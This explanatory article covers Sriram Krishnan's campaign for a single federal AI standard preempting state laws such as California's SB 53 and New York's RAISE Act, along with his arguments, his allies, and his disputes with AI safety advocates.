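# Sriram Krishnan's push for a single federal AI standard over state laws

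## Who Sriram Krishnan is and how the fight over state AI laws unfolded

Sriram Krishnan is an American technology executive and investor who served as Senior White House Policy Advisor on Artificial Intelligence from 20 January 2025 to 30 June 2026. Born in Chennai, he moved to the United States in 2007 to join Microsoft, later held senior product roles at Meta, Snap and Twitter, and was a general partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz from 2021 to 2024. In the White House he worked with David Sacks, the president's Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, and Michael Kratsios, the head of the Office of Science and Technology Policy. The three share credit for the AI Action Plan of July 2025, the administration's main statement of AI policy. Krishnan now holds no government post, though Bloomberg News reported in June 2026 that he planned to stay on as an adviser, according to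 PYMNTS in *Trump AI Adviser Sriram Krishan Departs*.

Krishnan has argued, both in office and since leaving, that a single federal standard should replace state AI laws. Congress has never passed a general AI law, and state legislatures have passed their own laws instead. Since May 2025, Republicans in Congress and the White House have tried several times to stop them.

### What preemption is, and which laws it would reach

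Federal preemption is the rule, based on the Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution, that a valid federal law overrides state law that conflicts with it or that Congress has chosen to displace. Congress can displace state law explicitly in a statute, or a court can find the displacement implied, for instance where nobody could obey both laws at once. Both kinds of preemption require an existing federal law, so a president cannot preempt a state law just by announcing a policy against it. This is why supporters of preemption keep going back to Congress.

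How much AI regulation remains depends on the kind of preemption. A moratorium bars states from enforcing their AI laws without replacing them, so if California could no longer make a company publish a safety plan, the company would have no legal duty to publish one. A federal standard replaces the state duty with a federal one. It can be a ceiling, which bars states from requiring more, or a floor, which leaves stricter state rules in force and overrides only weaker ones. "One federal standard" could describe a demanding ceiling, a nearly empty ceiling or, at a stretch, a floor, so people who support the idea can want quite different laws.

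Four state laws come up constantly in this fight. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time) to publish safety frameworks, protect whistleblowers and report serious incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, will require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 will require large frontier developers to undergo a yearly independent audit from 2028, which the law firm Morrison Foerster says is the first such requirement in any state. Colorado's AI Act of 2024 would instead have required companies that build or use AI for decisions such as hiring and lending to take reasonable care against discrimination.

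Only the Colorado law was on the books when the moratorium fight began. Governors signed the other three after it had failed.

### The moratorium of 2025

In May 2025 the House of Representatives approved a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws as part of the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a tax and spending package. According to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *AI Regulation and Federalism*, supporters argued that a pause would prevent legal fragmentation and give Congress time to write a national framework. The moratorium did not require Congress to write one.

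People disagreed even then about how much state law the moratorium would block. A commentary from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, presented it as a pause on new AI-only rules, with state privacy, consumer protection and fraud law still applying to AI companies. California House Democrats (2025), in a letter to Senate leaders on 5 June, described a ten-year ban on states enforcing "their own artificial intelligence (AI) laws and regulations". General statutes would have survived, but the letter is closer on the point that mattered most to the states, because a ban on enforcement also covers AI statutes already passed, including Colorado's. Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, backed the moratorium even though he had signed that act.

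Senator Ted Cruz of Texas, who chairs the Commerce Committee, led the effort in the Senate. His version turned the flat ban into a condition on federal broadband money. Late in June, Cruz and Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee agreed to cut the term to five years and to exempt some laws on child safety and on the use of a person's voice or likeness. Blackburn then backed away from the deal, and on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the provision. That margin exaggerates the opposition, since Cruz himself voted with the majority. Once the compromise had collapsed, there was no point in losing a vote over it, and supporters were free to try again.

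Krishnan appears to have made no statement on record about the moratorium itself, though there may be one among his many social media posts. Kratsios was the White House official who spoke up after its defeat. Whitford (2025), in *US AI policy lead Kratsios urges Congress to preempt state laws*, reported that on 30 July Kratsios asked Congress for a workable preemption plan and conceded that the executive branch could take only "pretty niche" action alone. The AI Action Plan, which carries Krishnan's name, had come out a week earlier. In it, the administration told agencies to consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI-related money, a milder version of the Senate's broadband idea. Later in 2025, at a POLITICO technology summit, Krishnan himself said that state-by-state regulation could hold the country back in what he called "an existential race with China".

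### The defence bill, and the order of December 2025

Republicans in Congress made a second attempt at preemption in November. Quinlan (2025) reported in *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* on 19 November that they were circulating preemption language. They hoped to add it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill, which attracts unrelated provisions because Congress passes it every year. House leaders dropped the idea in early December without a vote.

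Krishnan's part in that push is hard to determine. The best evidence came later and is general. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) described an aide who had worked alongside Sacks and Krishnan to influence AI policy and promote preemption on Capitol Hill. So Krishnan did lobby Congress for preemption, but it remains unclear which bills he lobbied on and what wording he proposed.

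The White House had meanwhile circulated a draft executive order, and President Trump signed the final version on 11 December 2025. At the ceremony, Trump said that developers needed "a central source of approval" instead of 50 separate ones (Hendrix, 2025, *Trump Signs Executive Order To Combat State AI Regulation*). The order creates no such source. The official text, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), consists of instructions to federal agencies, each a way to pressure states until Congress acts.

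The first is litigation. Trump gave the Attorney General 30 days to set up an AI Litigation Task Force whose only job is to contest state AI laws that clash with the order's policy, a "minimally burdensome national policy framework for AI". The order suggests arguing that a state law unconstitutionally regulates interstate commerce, that existing federal regulations preempt it, or that it is otherwise unlawful "in the Attorney General's judgment".

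The Secretary of Commerce had 90 days, until 11 March 2026, to publish a list of "onerous" state laws to target. The list had to include at least those that require AI models "to alter their truthful outputs" and those that may compel companies to disclose information in breach of the First Amendment's protection of free speech. The second category should worry lawmakers in California and New York, because their respective laws, SB 53 and the RAISE Act, consist mostly of disclosure requirements.

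States with laws on the Commerce list lose some federal broadband money, as far as federal law allows. The Broadband Equity Access and Deployment programme, or BEAD, pays states to extend internet networks, and listed states lose access to the "non-deployment funds" left over after construction. Trump also told every agency to review its discretionary grants and decide whether it could require states not to pass conflicting laws. A state that already had such a law could sign a binding agreement not to enforce it for the duration of the grant, which would amount to a moratorium in that state.

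The order also gave tasks to two independent regulators. Within 90 days of the Commerce list, the Federal Communications Commission was to open a proceeding on whether to adopt a federal reporting and disclosure standard that would preempt conflicting state laws. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was to issue a policy statement based on the argument that altering a model's truthful answers makes them deceptive. Because federal law bans deceptive business practices, a developer could not obey a state law requiring such changes without breaking federal law, which would therefore prevail. The order's example is Colorado's ban on "algorithmic discrimination," which Trump says might force models to give false results.

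Finally, Sacks and Kratsios, whom the order identifies only by office, were to draft a legislative recommendation for a uniform federal framework that preempts conflicting state laws. This is the only instruction with exemptions. The recommendation could not propose preempting otherwise lawful state laws on child safety, data centres and computing infrastructure (except for general permitting reforms), a state's own purchase and use of AI, or "other topics as shall be determined".

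These exemptions limit only what Sacks and Kratsios could ask of Congress, though press accounts often described them as carve-outs from the whole order. The order's text does not stop the task force from suing over a child safety law or Commerce from listing one. Sacks promised at the signing that the administration would not push back on child safety laws. It may well keep that promise, but Sacks has since left that post.

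Krishnan very probably helped to make the order, but nobody outside the White House can say which parts are his. A photograph in NTD's *Former Musk Adviser Sriram Krishnan Leaving White House AI Role* (2026) shows Trump handing him a pen after the signing, and the government's index to the Office of the Federal Register's *Remarks on Signing an Executive Order Ensuring a National Policy Framework* (2025) lists him among the people mentioned. Trump also said that month that without Krishnan "things on AI would not function well". But the order never mentions Krishnan's post, while it gives Sacks's post a role in the lawsuits, the list, the grants, both regulators' tasks and the recommendation. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Signs Order Seeking to Limit State-Level AI Regulation* (2025) named Sacks as the order's champion, after months of lobbying by companies including OpenAI and Google.

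### From the March 2026 framework to the June talks

On 20 March 2026, the White House published nonbinding legislative recommendations asking Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would preempt certain state AI laws. Reuters reported that Krishnan had been "involved in" the administration's wider efforts to create a national framework, according to Dawn's *White House AI policy adviser Krishnan to leave position* (2026). That is the most specific description of his role at this stage, but it leaves unclear what he did.

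Congress did not unite behind the framework. Nextgov's *White House official advocates for a 'give and take' on state AI preemption* (2026) (the official is Kratsios) reported that Blackburn had put out her own draft framework, while House Democrats and Senator Brian Schatz of Hawaii had introduced bills to counter federal action against state AI laws. On 4 June, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft that would have preempted state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). It would also have required certain developers to address risks before releasing a model, so, unlike in 2025, preemption would have come with federal requirements.

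The White House was by then pursuing a different deal. According to Axios' *Scoop* on the talks that month, it offered to support three measures that members of Congress wanted in return for preemption of some state AI laws: the Senate version of the Kids Online Safety Act, which would require online platforms to protect minors from certain harms; the NO FAKES Act, which would give people rights over AI replicas of their voice and likeness; and age verification requirements. Blackburn, whose retreat had helped defeat the moratorium a year before, led the negotiation. Her spokesperson denied that the package was "blanket pre-emption" and said it protected "kids, creators, and communities". Krishnan's own summary of the policy lists the same three subjects for protection, along with freedom from censorship.

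The bargain offered federal online safety laws in exchange for preemption, to address the concerns that had defeated preemption in 2025. It also drew new opponents. Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption for federal online safety laws*, noted objections from free speech groups. The Axios account of the talks does not mention Krishnan, who had already announced on 6 June that he would leave at the end of the month. The talks produced no law.

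### Where preemption stands in December 2026

No federal statute yet preempts state AI laws. As of 29 November, the year's main attempts were Trump's order, the March recommendations and a policy statement that one agency had only proposed, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

Trump gave the FTC until 11 March to issue the agency statement. On 1 July the commission voted 2 to 0 to ask for public comment on a draft. Under that draft, federal law impliedly preempts a law like Colorado's AI Act to the extent that the two conflict. By then Colorado had already changed its law. The Justice Department and Elon Musk's xAI had both sued over the 2024 act, and on 14 May, before any court ruled, Polis signed a milder replacement that relies mainly on notices. The pressure may have worked there, although Polis had been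 unenthusiastic about the 2024 act for some time. Elsewhere it seems to have deterred few legislators. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations, but some states are forging ahead* (2026) found that states were increasingly passing AI rules six months after the order, and Illinois enacted SB 315 the following month.

The leading bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, after Krishnan had left office. The sponsors reworked their June draft over seven weeks and narrowed its preemption, according to their announcement on Capitol Releases. The bill would require the largest developers to publish safety frameworks, undergo independent audits and report critical incidents to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. States could not place "new substantive obligations" on developers for risk transparency, third-party auditing or incident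 reporting. The bill would not preempt generally applicable law, rules for those who deploy or use AI, protections for minors or state procurement rules. As Broadband Breakfast points out, this is narrower than what the administration has sought. The bill also targets the same subjects that SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 cover.

After the midterm elections, Democrats will control both chambers from January, Smith (2026) notes in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*. Smith expects the patchwork of state laws to outlast the election but thinks a federal standard has become more likely. On 19 November Trahan published a new outline of the bill that calls for "floor preemption". This is a large change. If the federal rule gave developers 15 days to report an incident, New York would keep its 72-hour deadline under a floor but lose it under a ceiling. With a floor, companies would still have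 to follow different state rules, which is the complaint that started the dispute.

Senate Democrats are also still debating how to set up guardrails quickly, according to the Associated Press' *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly* (2026). One senator has proposed a select committee on AI. Any bill the new Congress passes will need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber, and Trump has asked for a standard that is "minimally burdensome".

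## Krishnan's case for one federal standard, and its allies

Krishnan gave the fullest version of his argument about a month after he left government, in an interview recorded on 28 July 2026 for the lawyer John Quinn's podcast, Law, disrupted. Quinn's firm represents Andreessen Horowitz, Krishnan's former employer, and Krishnan said he and Quinn were in "violent agreement" about state laws. He had made several of the same points in office, at two Washington summits in September 2025 and around the signing of the December 2025 order.

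The strongest version of the argument is that a developer releases the same AI model to the whole country at once, so a state that regulates the model also regulates it for people who cannot vote in that state. When several states do this, the costs add up, and they fall hardest on young companies. Chinese developers are close behind, and AI is changing too fast for detailed rules to last. On this view, Congress should therefore pass one light national law and stop the states from adding to it.

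### Who writes the rules, and what they cost

At POLITICO's summit on 16 September 2025, Krishnan said "we don't want California to set the rules for AI", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Trump AI Advisor Touts Plan to Secure U.S. Leadership* (2025). In the Quinn interview, he also named New York and said big states "can really lay down the law for how the country acts". Policy analyst Andrew Lokay explained in The Hill's *‘We have no peers’* that companies may find it simpler to follow California's rules everywhere than to treat Californians differently. Krishnan's main example is SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. He says it would have made open-source models "de facto illegal" across the country, but that reading of the bill is contested.

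His other complaint is about cost. He told Quinn that nobody wants a startup to "hire a bunch of lawyers in a compliance department" to work out how to launch a model in 50 states. The products he listed were ChatGPT, Claude, Muse Spark and Grok, whose makers can afford lawyers. On CNBC on 12 December 2025, while still in office, he said the order would spare companies from over 1,000 existing state regulations, according to a paraphrase in New India Abroad's *White House will work with Congress on single framework for AI*. That number matches the usual count of AI bills that state legislators introduced in 2025, most of which never became law.

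These two complaints are in tension. If companies apply California's rule everywhere, there is no patchwork, and the only remaining objection is to who wrote the rule. If they adapt to each state instead, California governs only what happens in California, and the objection is to the expense. Krishnan combined the two complaints when he told Quinn that the administration did not want "50 different states, especially New York and California, setting the rules". A company can face both problems at once, for instance if it follows New York's reporting deadline and Illinois's audit requirement. Even then, it would probably follow the strictest rule on each subject and would not need 50 compliance plans.

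The complaints also call for different remedies. States could lower compliance costs without Congress by copying each other's statutes or accepting each other's filings. But only a federal ceiling, not a federal floor, would satisfy someone who thinks California should not make national policy.

The complaint about who decides is a stronger objection than cost to a law like SB 53, because a developer can publish one safety framework for the whole country. Cost is a better argument against rules on hiring or lending, where a small company may have to act differently in different states.

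### The European example

Krishnan cited Europe as a warning. He told Quinn that when he travelled there after leaving the White House, he could not use Muse Spark, Meta's AI model, because Meta had decided to "give up" on a European launch, which it considered too complicated.

He may well have been unable to use it, but Meta's statements do not support the reason he gave. When Meta released the model in April 2026, it promised in *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) to bring the upgrade everywhere it already offered its Meta AI app and website. New features would come to the United States first and to more countries "in the coming weeks". Engadget's *Meta's Muse Spark model brings reasoning capabilities to the Meta AI app* (2026) described the release the same way. The upgrade should have reached at least part of Europe, where Meta began rolling out its assistant in March 2025.

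Krishnan may have been thinking of that earlier launch. In *Europe, Meet Your Newest Assistant* (2025), Meta blamed Europe's "complex regulatory system" for a delay of well over a year after the American release. On 7 December 2026, it announced in *Meet Muse* (2026) that its personal agent had arrived in the EU. The agent runs on Muse Spark and had reached Americans three months earlier, on 8 September, according to iTouch.hu's *Meta Muse AI ügynök elérhető az EU-ban* (2026). So European rules may well have delayed Meta's products, which is a real drawback, but they have not kept the company out of the EU.

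A bigger weakness of the example is that Europe already has a single standard, the EU's AI Act, which covers 27 countries. If the Act delays a model, the cause is what it requires, not a patchwork of different laws. Krishnan's example is therefore an argument for light rules, and he would presumably like a single American law as demanding as Europe's even less than the current patchwork.

### The race with China and the early internet

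Krishnan says the United States needs light rules because it is in a race with China. At an Axios summit on 17 September 2025, he defined winning as getting most of the world to use American chips, models and applications. "The metric is market share," he said, Axios reported in *How the White House defines the AI race with China*. He suggested tracking it by how much text each country's models process, though Axios noted that this would be hard to measure for Chinese systems. Without such figures, it is hard to tell whether any state law has affected the race.

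He mostly doesn't explain how state laws affect market share. Presumably, rules delay releases, and companies lose customers as a result. His remarks to Quinn about open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify, suggest a better argument. In September 2025 he had spoken of "an insurmountable lead" for the United States if it built fast enough. By July 2026 he described the lead as small, because Chinese open-weight models had come very close to the best American systems. He said American open-weight models were "near the Chinese models, but probably not ahead". Companies like open-weight models because they are cheap and easy to adapt.

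If a state made developers liable for whatever strangers did with a downloaded model, American companies might stop releasing downloadable models, and their customers could switch to Chinese ones. This is a serious argument against that kind of liability, but a much weaker one against making a company publish a safety plan. Krishnan gave Quinn no estimate of how much time or how many sales a company would lose by publishing one.

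At the POLITICO summit, he also compared AI to the internet of the 1990s, when heavy rules could have stifled an industry that nobody yet understood. The comparison is an argument for restraint by every government, including Congress, so it supports a moratorium better than it supports a federal standard. Krishnan did not take it that far, and said at the same event that government should have a role in testing standards and in keeping sensitive equipment from adversaries. For most of the 1990s, Washington also made an exception for security by restricting exports of web browsers with strong encryption.

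### What the four Cs would protect

Krishnan told Quinn that federal policy would still address four concerns, which he calls the four Cs. For creators, it would stop people from using AI to pass off a song as Taylor Swift's. It would give communities some say over data centres built near them, and protect children from chatbots that encourage them to do unhealthy things. The fourth C is censorship, which he said the policy would address by removing bias from AI models.

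Foundation for American Innovation's *The White House AI Framework Represents Real Progress* credits the phrase to Sacks, and the idea seems to have come from conservatives who opposed the moratorium. Senator Blackburn warned in 2025 that the moratorium could let technology companies exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives", as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Against the Federal Moratorium on State-Level Regulation of AI* (2025). The conservative lawyer Mike Davis uses "conservatives" in place of censorship in his version. In South Shore Press' *AI Rules Must Cover the Four Cs*, he says that anyone who wants preemption has "to deal with those issues".

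The list looks like a set of concessions to the Republicans who helped defeat the moratorium, which would also explain its gaps. Quinn had asked about AI in hiring and about deepfakes, which he said were the most common subjects of state AI law. Krishnan replied that the four Cs "capture all the issues that you talked about". They cover deepfakes reasonably well, but they don't clearly cover a job applicant whom an AI system rejects unfairly, unless "bias" means discrimination as well as political slant. The December 2025 order suggests it doesn't, since the order criticizes Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination. The list also omits catastrophic risk from frontier models, the subject of SB 53 and the RAISE Act.

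Krishnan also said that until Congress acts, the order "lays out all the four things that we protect people from". The order names the four subjects only as aims for a future federal law, and it gives a singer or a parent no new right to enforce.

### No licence, but an early look

For the most capable models, Krishnan relies on cooperation between companies and the government. On 3 July 2026, three days after his post ended, he told the Financial Times, "There will not be an FDA for AI," meaning that no agency would approve models the way the Food and Drug Administration approves medicines. PYMNTS's *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'* (2026) quoted him as saying that an agency that forced developers to hire lawyers before each release would be "sand in the gears".

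He cited nuclear power to Quinn as a second warning, claiming that for more than thirty years before this administration "not a single reactor was approved". That is an exaggeration, because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission licensed two reactors at the Vogtle plant in Georgia in 2012. But they were the first licensed since the 1970s, so his point about slow approval largely holds.

Krishnan supports voluntary early access. Companies whose models have very strong hacking abilities would show them to the government, perhaps a few days before release, so that officials could repair weak systems first. He recalled the vice president asking who would protect a water treatment plant in Indiana that had no large security budget. Krishnan stressed that early access would involve only a few companies and a few dangerous capabilities, and that an executive order from earlier that summer had ruled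 out licensing.

There is reason to doubt how voluntary this is. Weeks before the Financial Times interview, the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw the latest version of Mythos, its model with advanced hacking abilities, and delayed the launch of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. It had also opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to an earlier Mythos preview from roughly 50 companies to 120, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Yet when Quinn asked whether the government could block a release after looking at a model, Krishnan called the question "theoretical and moot", saying the companies and the government shared the same goals.

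Anthropic faced this question in practice. A licensing agency would be slower and affect more companies, but it would normally publish its criteria and allow appeals. Under Krishnan's approach, most developers never deal with the government, but the few that do have little protection if officials change their minds. The public also learns less than under SB 53, because a private briefing for officials does not replace a published safety framework.

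Krishnan also praised a plan for a standards body from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, calling it "a wonderful proposal". Quinn described it as a US-led global watchdog that would review models for 30 days before release. Krishnan said Quinn had misread it and that it was a plan for the industry to police itself, like the Motion Picture Association of America, which Hollywood studios used to rate films and keep the government out. He wanted companies from allied countries to take part but opposed handing control to "a bunch of bureaucrats in another country".

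The film comparison makes self-regulation sound easier than it would be. A bad film rating mostly affects people who chose to see the film, but a model that helps hackers can harm people who never used it. Self-regulation can also be much stricter than Hollywood's. In American finance, FINRA, an industry body supervised by a federal agency, writes rules for brokers and can expel them. Krishnan did not say whether an AI body should have similar powers.

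When Trump signed the December 2025 order, he said that developers needed "a central source of approval". Taken literally, that is the FDA for AI that Krishnan says will never exist. Trump may only have meant that companies should answer to one government instead of 50, and the March 2026 framework is closer to Krishnan's position. *What the Headlines Get Wrong About Trump’s AI Plan*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, notes that the framework asks Congress not to create "any new federal rulemaking body to regulate AI". But the White House did act as a central source of approval for the handful of models that worried the government in 2026.

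Krishnan's standard would block state AI laws while placing few requirements on frontier developers. Nothing he proposed to Quinn would legally require developers to publish a safety plan, hire an auditor or report an incident.

### Where the allies differ

Krishnan's allies all want to stop the states, but they disagree about what should come afterwards.

Krishnan's closest ally is Sacks, his boss in the White House. In *David Sacks says AI preemption won't apply to state laws*, Sacks called for "one rulebook" and denied that this meant an "AI amnesty" or an "AI moratorium". He said it would spare child safety laws and promised that communities would not have to accept unwanted data centres.

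Kratsios is more open about the bargaining. In March 2026 he said that "we can't have preemption without other stuff attached to it", according to Nextgov's *White House official advocates for a ‘give and take’*. This approach has won over at least one opponent of the moratorium, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri, who voted to remove it in 2025. Hawley said that asking Congress for a federal standard was "a very different thing" from just blocking state laws.

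Cruz has been more willing to block state laws first and leave the federal standard for later. Two months after the moratorium's defeat, he said the idea was "not dead at all", and at the POLITICO summit where Krishnan also spoke, he suggested that a ten-year ban was still possible, according to Akin Gump's *Politico AI/Tech Summit* (2025).

Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, also supported the moratorium. In *Expert Perspectives on 10-Year Moratorium on Enforcement of US State AI Laws*, he warned of "the Mother of All Regulatory Patchworks" and, like the AEI commentary, noted that general state laws would still apply to AI companies. He added that states could even pass new laws, provided these did not single out AI or reach into other states. This view leaves little for a federal AI standard to do. It is simpler than Krishnan's position, but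 it depends on existing laws covering new problems. A law on deceptive sales practices, for instance, does not require a developer to report a dangerous malfunction.

In *Who Regulates AI?*, Andreessen Horowitz divides responsibility differently, arguing that states should regulate harmful uses of AI within their borders and Congress should regulate how companies build models. Kevin Frazier, a University of Texas law fellow who took part in the discussion, compared this to cars, saying California may set its own speed limits but should not redesign every engine in the country. The firm also makes a constitutional argument that Krishnan did not make to Quinn. It says states risk exceeding their authority when they regulate model development, because the Constitution gives Congress power over interstate commerce. If that is right, courts could strike down some state laws without a new federal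 statute.

The line between use and development is harder to draw than the car comparison suggests. Frazier gave Colorado's AI Act as an example of a state regulating the technology itself, yet much of that law concerned companies using AI to decide whom to hire or lend to, which looks like a harmful use within a state's borders. Frazier also said that the "vast majority" of the roughly 1,100 state bills were narrow and aimed at local concerns, so the figure of 1,000 is a poor measure of the problem that worries him, a16z and Krishnan.

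### The charge that industry ties shaped the policy

Krishnan's critics point out that his policy closely matches what his old firm wanted. Revolving Door Project's *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a profile by a group that tracks corporate influence on government, says he helped draft the AI Action Plan, the December 2025 order and the March 2026 framework. It also quotes him celebrating the order, which he said would protect against "onerous state laws" and help the United States "dominate and lead in this AI race". The profile presents this record alongside his years as a partner at Andreessen Horowitz, when the firm's founders, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, each gave $2.5 million to a group supporting Trump's campaign and $12.5 million to a cryptocurrency campaign fund. The Consumer Federation of America complained more broadly that the framework echoed Trump's "tech-industry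 advisors/donors".

Krishnan does not appear to have answered the charge directly. His closest reply was a comment to the Financial Times about the administration: "We are not in the business of picking winners and losers."

Krishnan and Andreessen Horowitz both object to the patchwork of state laws and to big states setting national rules, and the firm invests in companies that would benefit from lighter regulation. But the profile does not show that the firm asked him for anything, or that he kept a financial interest in it while in office. The donations came from the founders, and he may simply share the views of many technology investors. His background is a good reason to check his claims about what state laws cost companies, though his background would matter more if he had given figures for those costs.

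## Krishnan's criticism of AI safety advocates, and their replies

Krishnan's standard would require little of frontier developers, apparently in part because he distrusts AI safety advocates, who want stricter rules to prevent severe harm from advanced AI. Some advocates belong to effective altruism (EA), a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to do the most good and funds much AI safety work. In office, Krishnan argued that AI safety advocates had been wrong about how soon very powerful AI would arrive, and that their organisations were too narrow to trust on policy. Since leaving, he has talked about the speed of AI progress much as they do.

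### "Effectively proven wrong"

OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and many people found it a smaller step than they had expected. Later that month Krishnan posted on X that the notion of imminent AGI had been "a distraction and harmful and now effectively proven wrong". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Krishnan promised to write about the subject separately, but the only evidence he offered at the time was GPT-5.

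Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, gave a more mundane explanation. He wrote that OpenAI had overhyped a good model and bungled the launch, and that the model performed about as well as the existing trend predicted. He added that the trend would transform the world if it continued. A commentator who posts as Prinz pointed out that OpenAI had chosen to name a cheap, fast model GPT-5. The company also had an unreleased reasoning model that had reached gold-medal level at the international olympiads in mathematics and informatics, so GPT-5 was a poor guide to what the company could build.

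Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a weekly newsletter on AI, focused on the word "imminent". If Krishnan meant within six months, or perhaps a year, Mowshowitz thought the view reasonable. But in policy arguments the word usually means years rather than decades, and one disappointing release could not rule out AGI on that timescale. Even Gary Marcus, a scientist who has long argued that current methods are reaching their limits, put AGI 8 to 15 years away, which would still leave a government that accepted his estimate with a lot to prepare for.

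### Sacks against Anthropic

The next dispute began with a speech by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, at a conference called The Curve. Clark said that AI was "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine", and that he was deeply afraid of it. He published the text in October 2025. On policy, he asked only that AI companies tell more people what worries them, listen to the answers and work out a policy from there.

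Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" and was "principally responsible for the state regulatory frenzy". Regulatory capture is when an industry bends regulation to serve itself, for instance through rules that smaller rivals cannot afford to follow. When the California senator Scott Wiener defended Anthropic, Sacks took it as proof that they were working together to impose "the Left's vision of AI regulation", according to Transformer's *A deal not worth making*. Krishnan did not repeat the charge of capture in the parts of his own post that his critics answered.

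Clark answered that Anthropic had supported SB 53 because it was a light transparency law that would produce evidence for later federal rules. He said transparency was "best handled federally" and should include a threshold to protect startups. Mowshowitz (2025), in *AI #138 Part 2*, added that SB 53 was the only state bill he remembered Anthropic endorsing outright, and that Sacks had praised it a week earlier as a possible model for a national framework. But Anthropic had also lobbied against the moratorium, so Sacks was right that the company stood in the way of what the White House wanted.

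The capture theory fits SB 53 badly because the law's main duties fall on large frontier developers, including Anthropic. A company that wanted to crush startups would be unlikely to choose a rule that leaves them out. Anthropic's fear also looks genuine. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, judged that Clark and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, "aren't faking it" and called the dispute a real philosophical divide. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, answered the same charge in general terms, pointing out that the heads of AI companies gave these warnings before they had companies that could benefit.

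Liron Shapira, a safety commentator whom Albergotti quoted, accepted that Anthropic's staff were truly worried and thought this made the company hypocritical, since it was building what it feared. A company can also believe its own warnings about danger and still profit from making them.

### Krishnan's post on the safety lobby

Krishnan joined in with a long post titled "On AI safety lobbying". He began by offering several explanations for the anger at Sacks, including that the safety lobby had allied itself with the left and was now out of power. Judging by the replies, he also revisited old fights, among them those over the British government's 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park and open-source models.

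Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who studies AI risk, conceded part of this. He wrote that safety advocates had lobbied and had been influential, particularly with the Biden administration. He was also partly sympathetic on open source, because he was unsure when a model becomes too powerful to release. But he disagreed about why people were angry. He said they were angry because Sacks had accused Clark of deliberate scaremongering, which those who knew Clark thought untrue, and that they feared a disaster, not the loss of office. The left-right framing is also hard to reconcile with the Senate's 99 to 1 vote against the moratorium, even allowing for the moratorium's supporters who gave up at the end.

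Safety advocates took the rest of the post most seriously. Krishnan said that many safety organisations had smart people, some of them his friends, who did good technical work. But he thought the organisations "lack epistemic humility on their biases" and hire from too narrow a range of opinion, and that this taints their work. He then asked them a series of questions.

Krishnan asked, "How many of your employees have p(doom) < 10%?", using a slang term for a person's estimate of the chance that AI leads to catastrophe. Mowshowitz thought 10% was an oddly low threshold and would have asked about 50% instead. He also doubted that people who saw little danger would want such jobs. In a 2024 survey that Alexander cites, Grace and colleagues questioned 1,580 researchers who had presented at large AI conferences, most of them academics. Over half put the chance of human extinction or something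 comparably bad at 10% or more, so Krishnan's threshold falls near the middle of the field. An organisation whose employees were all on one side of it, whether above, as he suspected, or below, would be unrepresentative.

Krishnan also asked why Open Philanthropy and similar organisations funded most forecasters of AI timelines. Open Philanthropy is a large EA-associated funder that gets most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Mowshowitz replied that hardly anyone else would pay for such forecasts, and that the government had closed the Pentagon office that came closest to doing so. He admitted that "superforecasters", people with strong records in forecasting contests, gave longer timelines and lower risk estimates when researchers asked them the same questions. He thought those answers were nonsense but said they should still count for something. Ó hÉigeartaigh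 said more bluntly that parts of the movement had fixed too firmly on very short timelines, and that its forecasters had not always drawn on a wide enough set of experts.

Judging people by their funders can mislead in the other direction too. Krishnan urged safety groups to engage with critics such as Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who regards AI as a "normal technology". Open Philanthropy had given Narayanan $863,143 to develop a test of AI research ability. Another of these critics was Nirit Weiss-Blatt, whom Mowshowitz refuses to debate because he thinks she argues in bad faith. A month later Sacks used her research to claim that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had manufactured public distrust of AI with $1 billion of donors' money. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) quoted the EA blogger Matthew Adelstein's answer that a risk is no less serious because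 some wealthy people agree that it is. That is correct, and it applies equally to the investors on Krishnan's side. *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (Johnston, 2026) traced a wave of attacks on safety advocates in September 2026, after Krishnan had left government, largely to accounts linked to the White House and the industry, including Andreessen Horowitz.

Krishnan also asked how often safety groups talked to people who use and sell AI in ordinary life. Mowshowitz agreed that some should do this more, but thought it would reveal little about systems that do not exist yet. The disagreement stems largely from Krishnan judging AI mainly by what people do with it now, while the advocates are arguing about what it will be able to do later.

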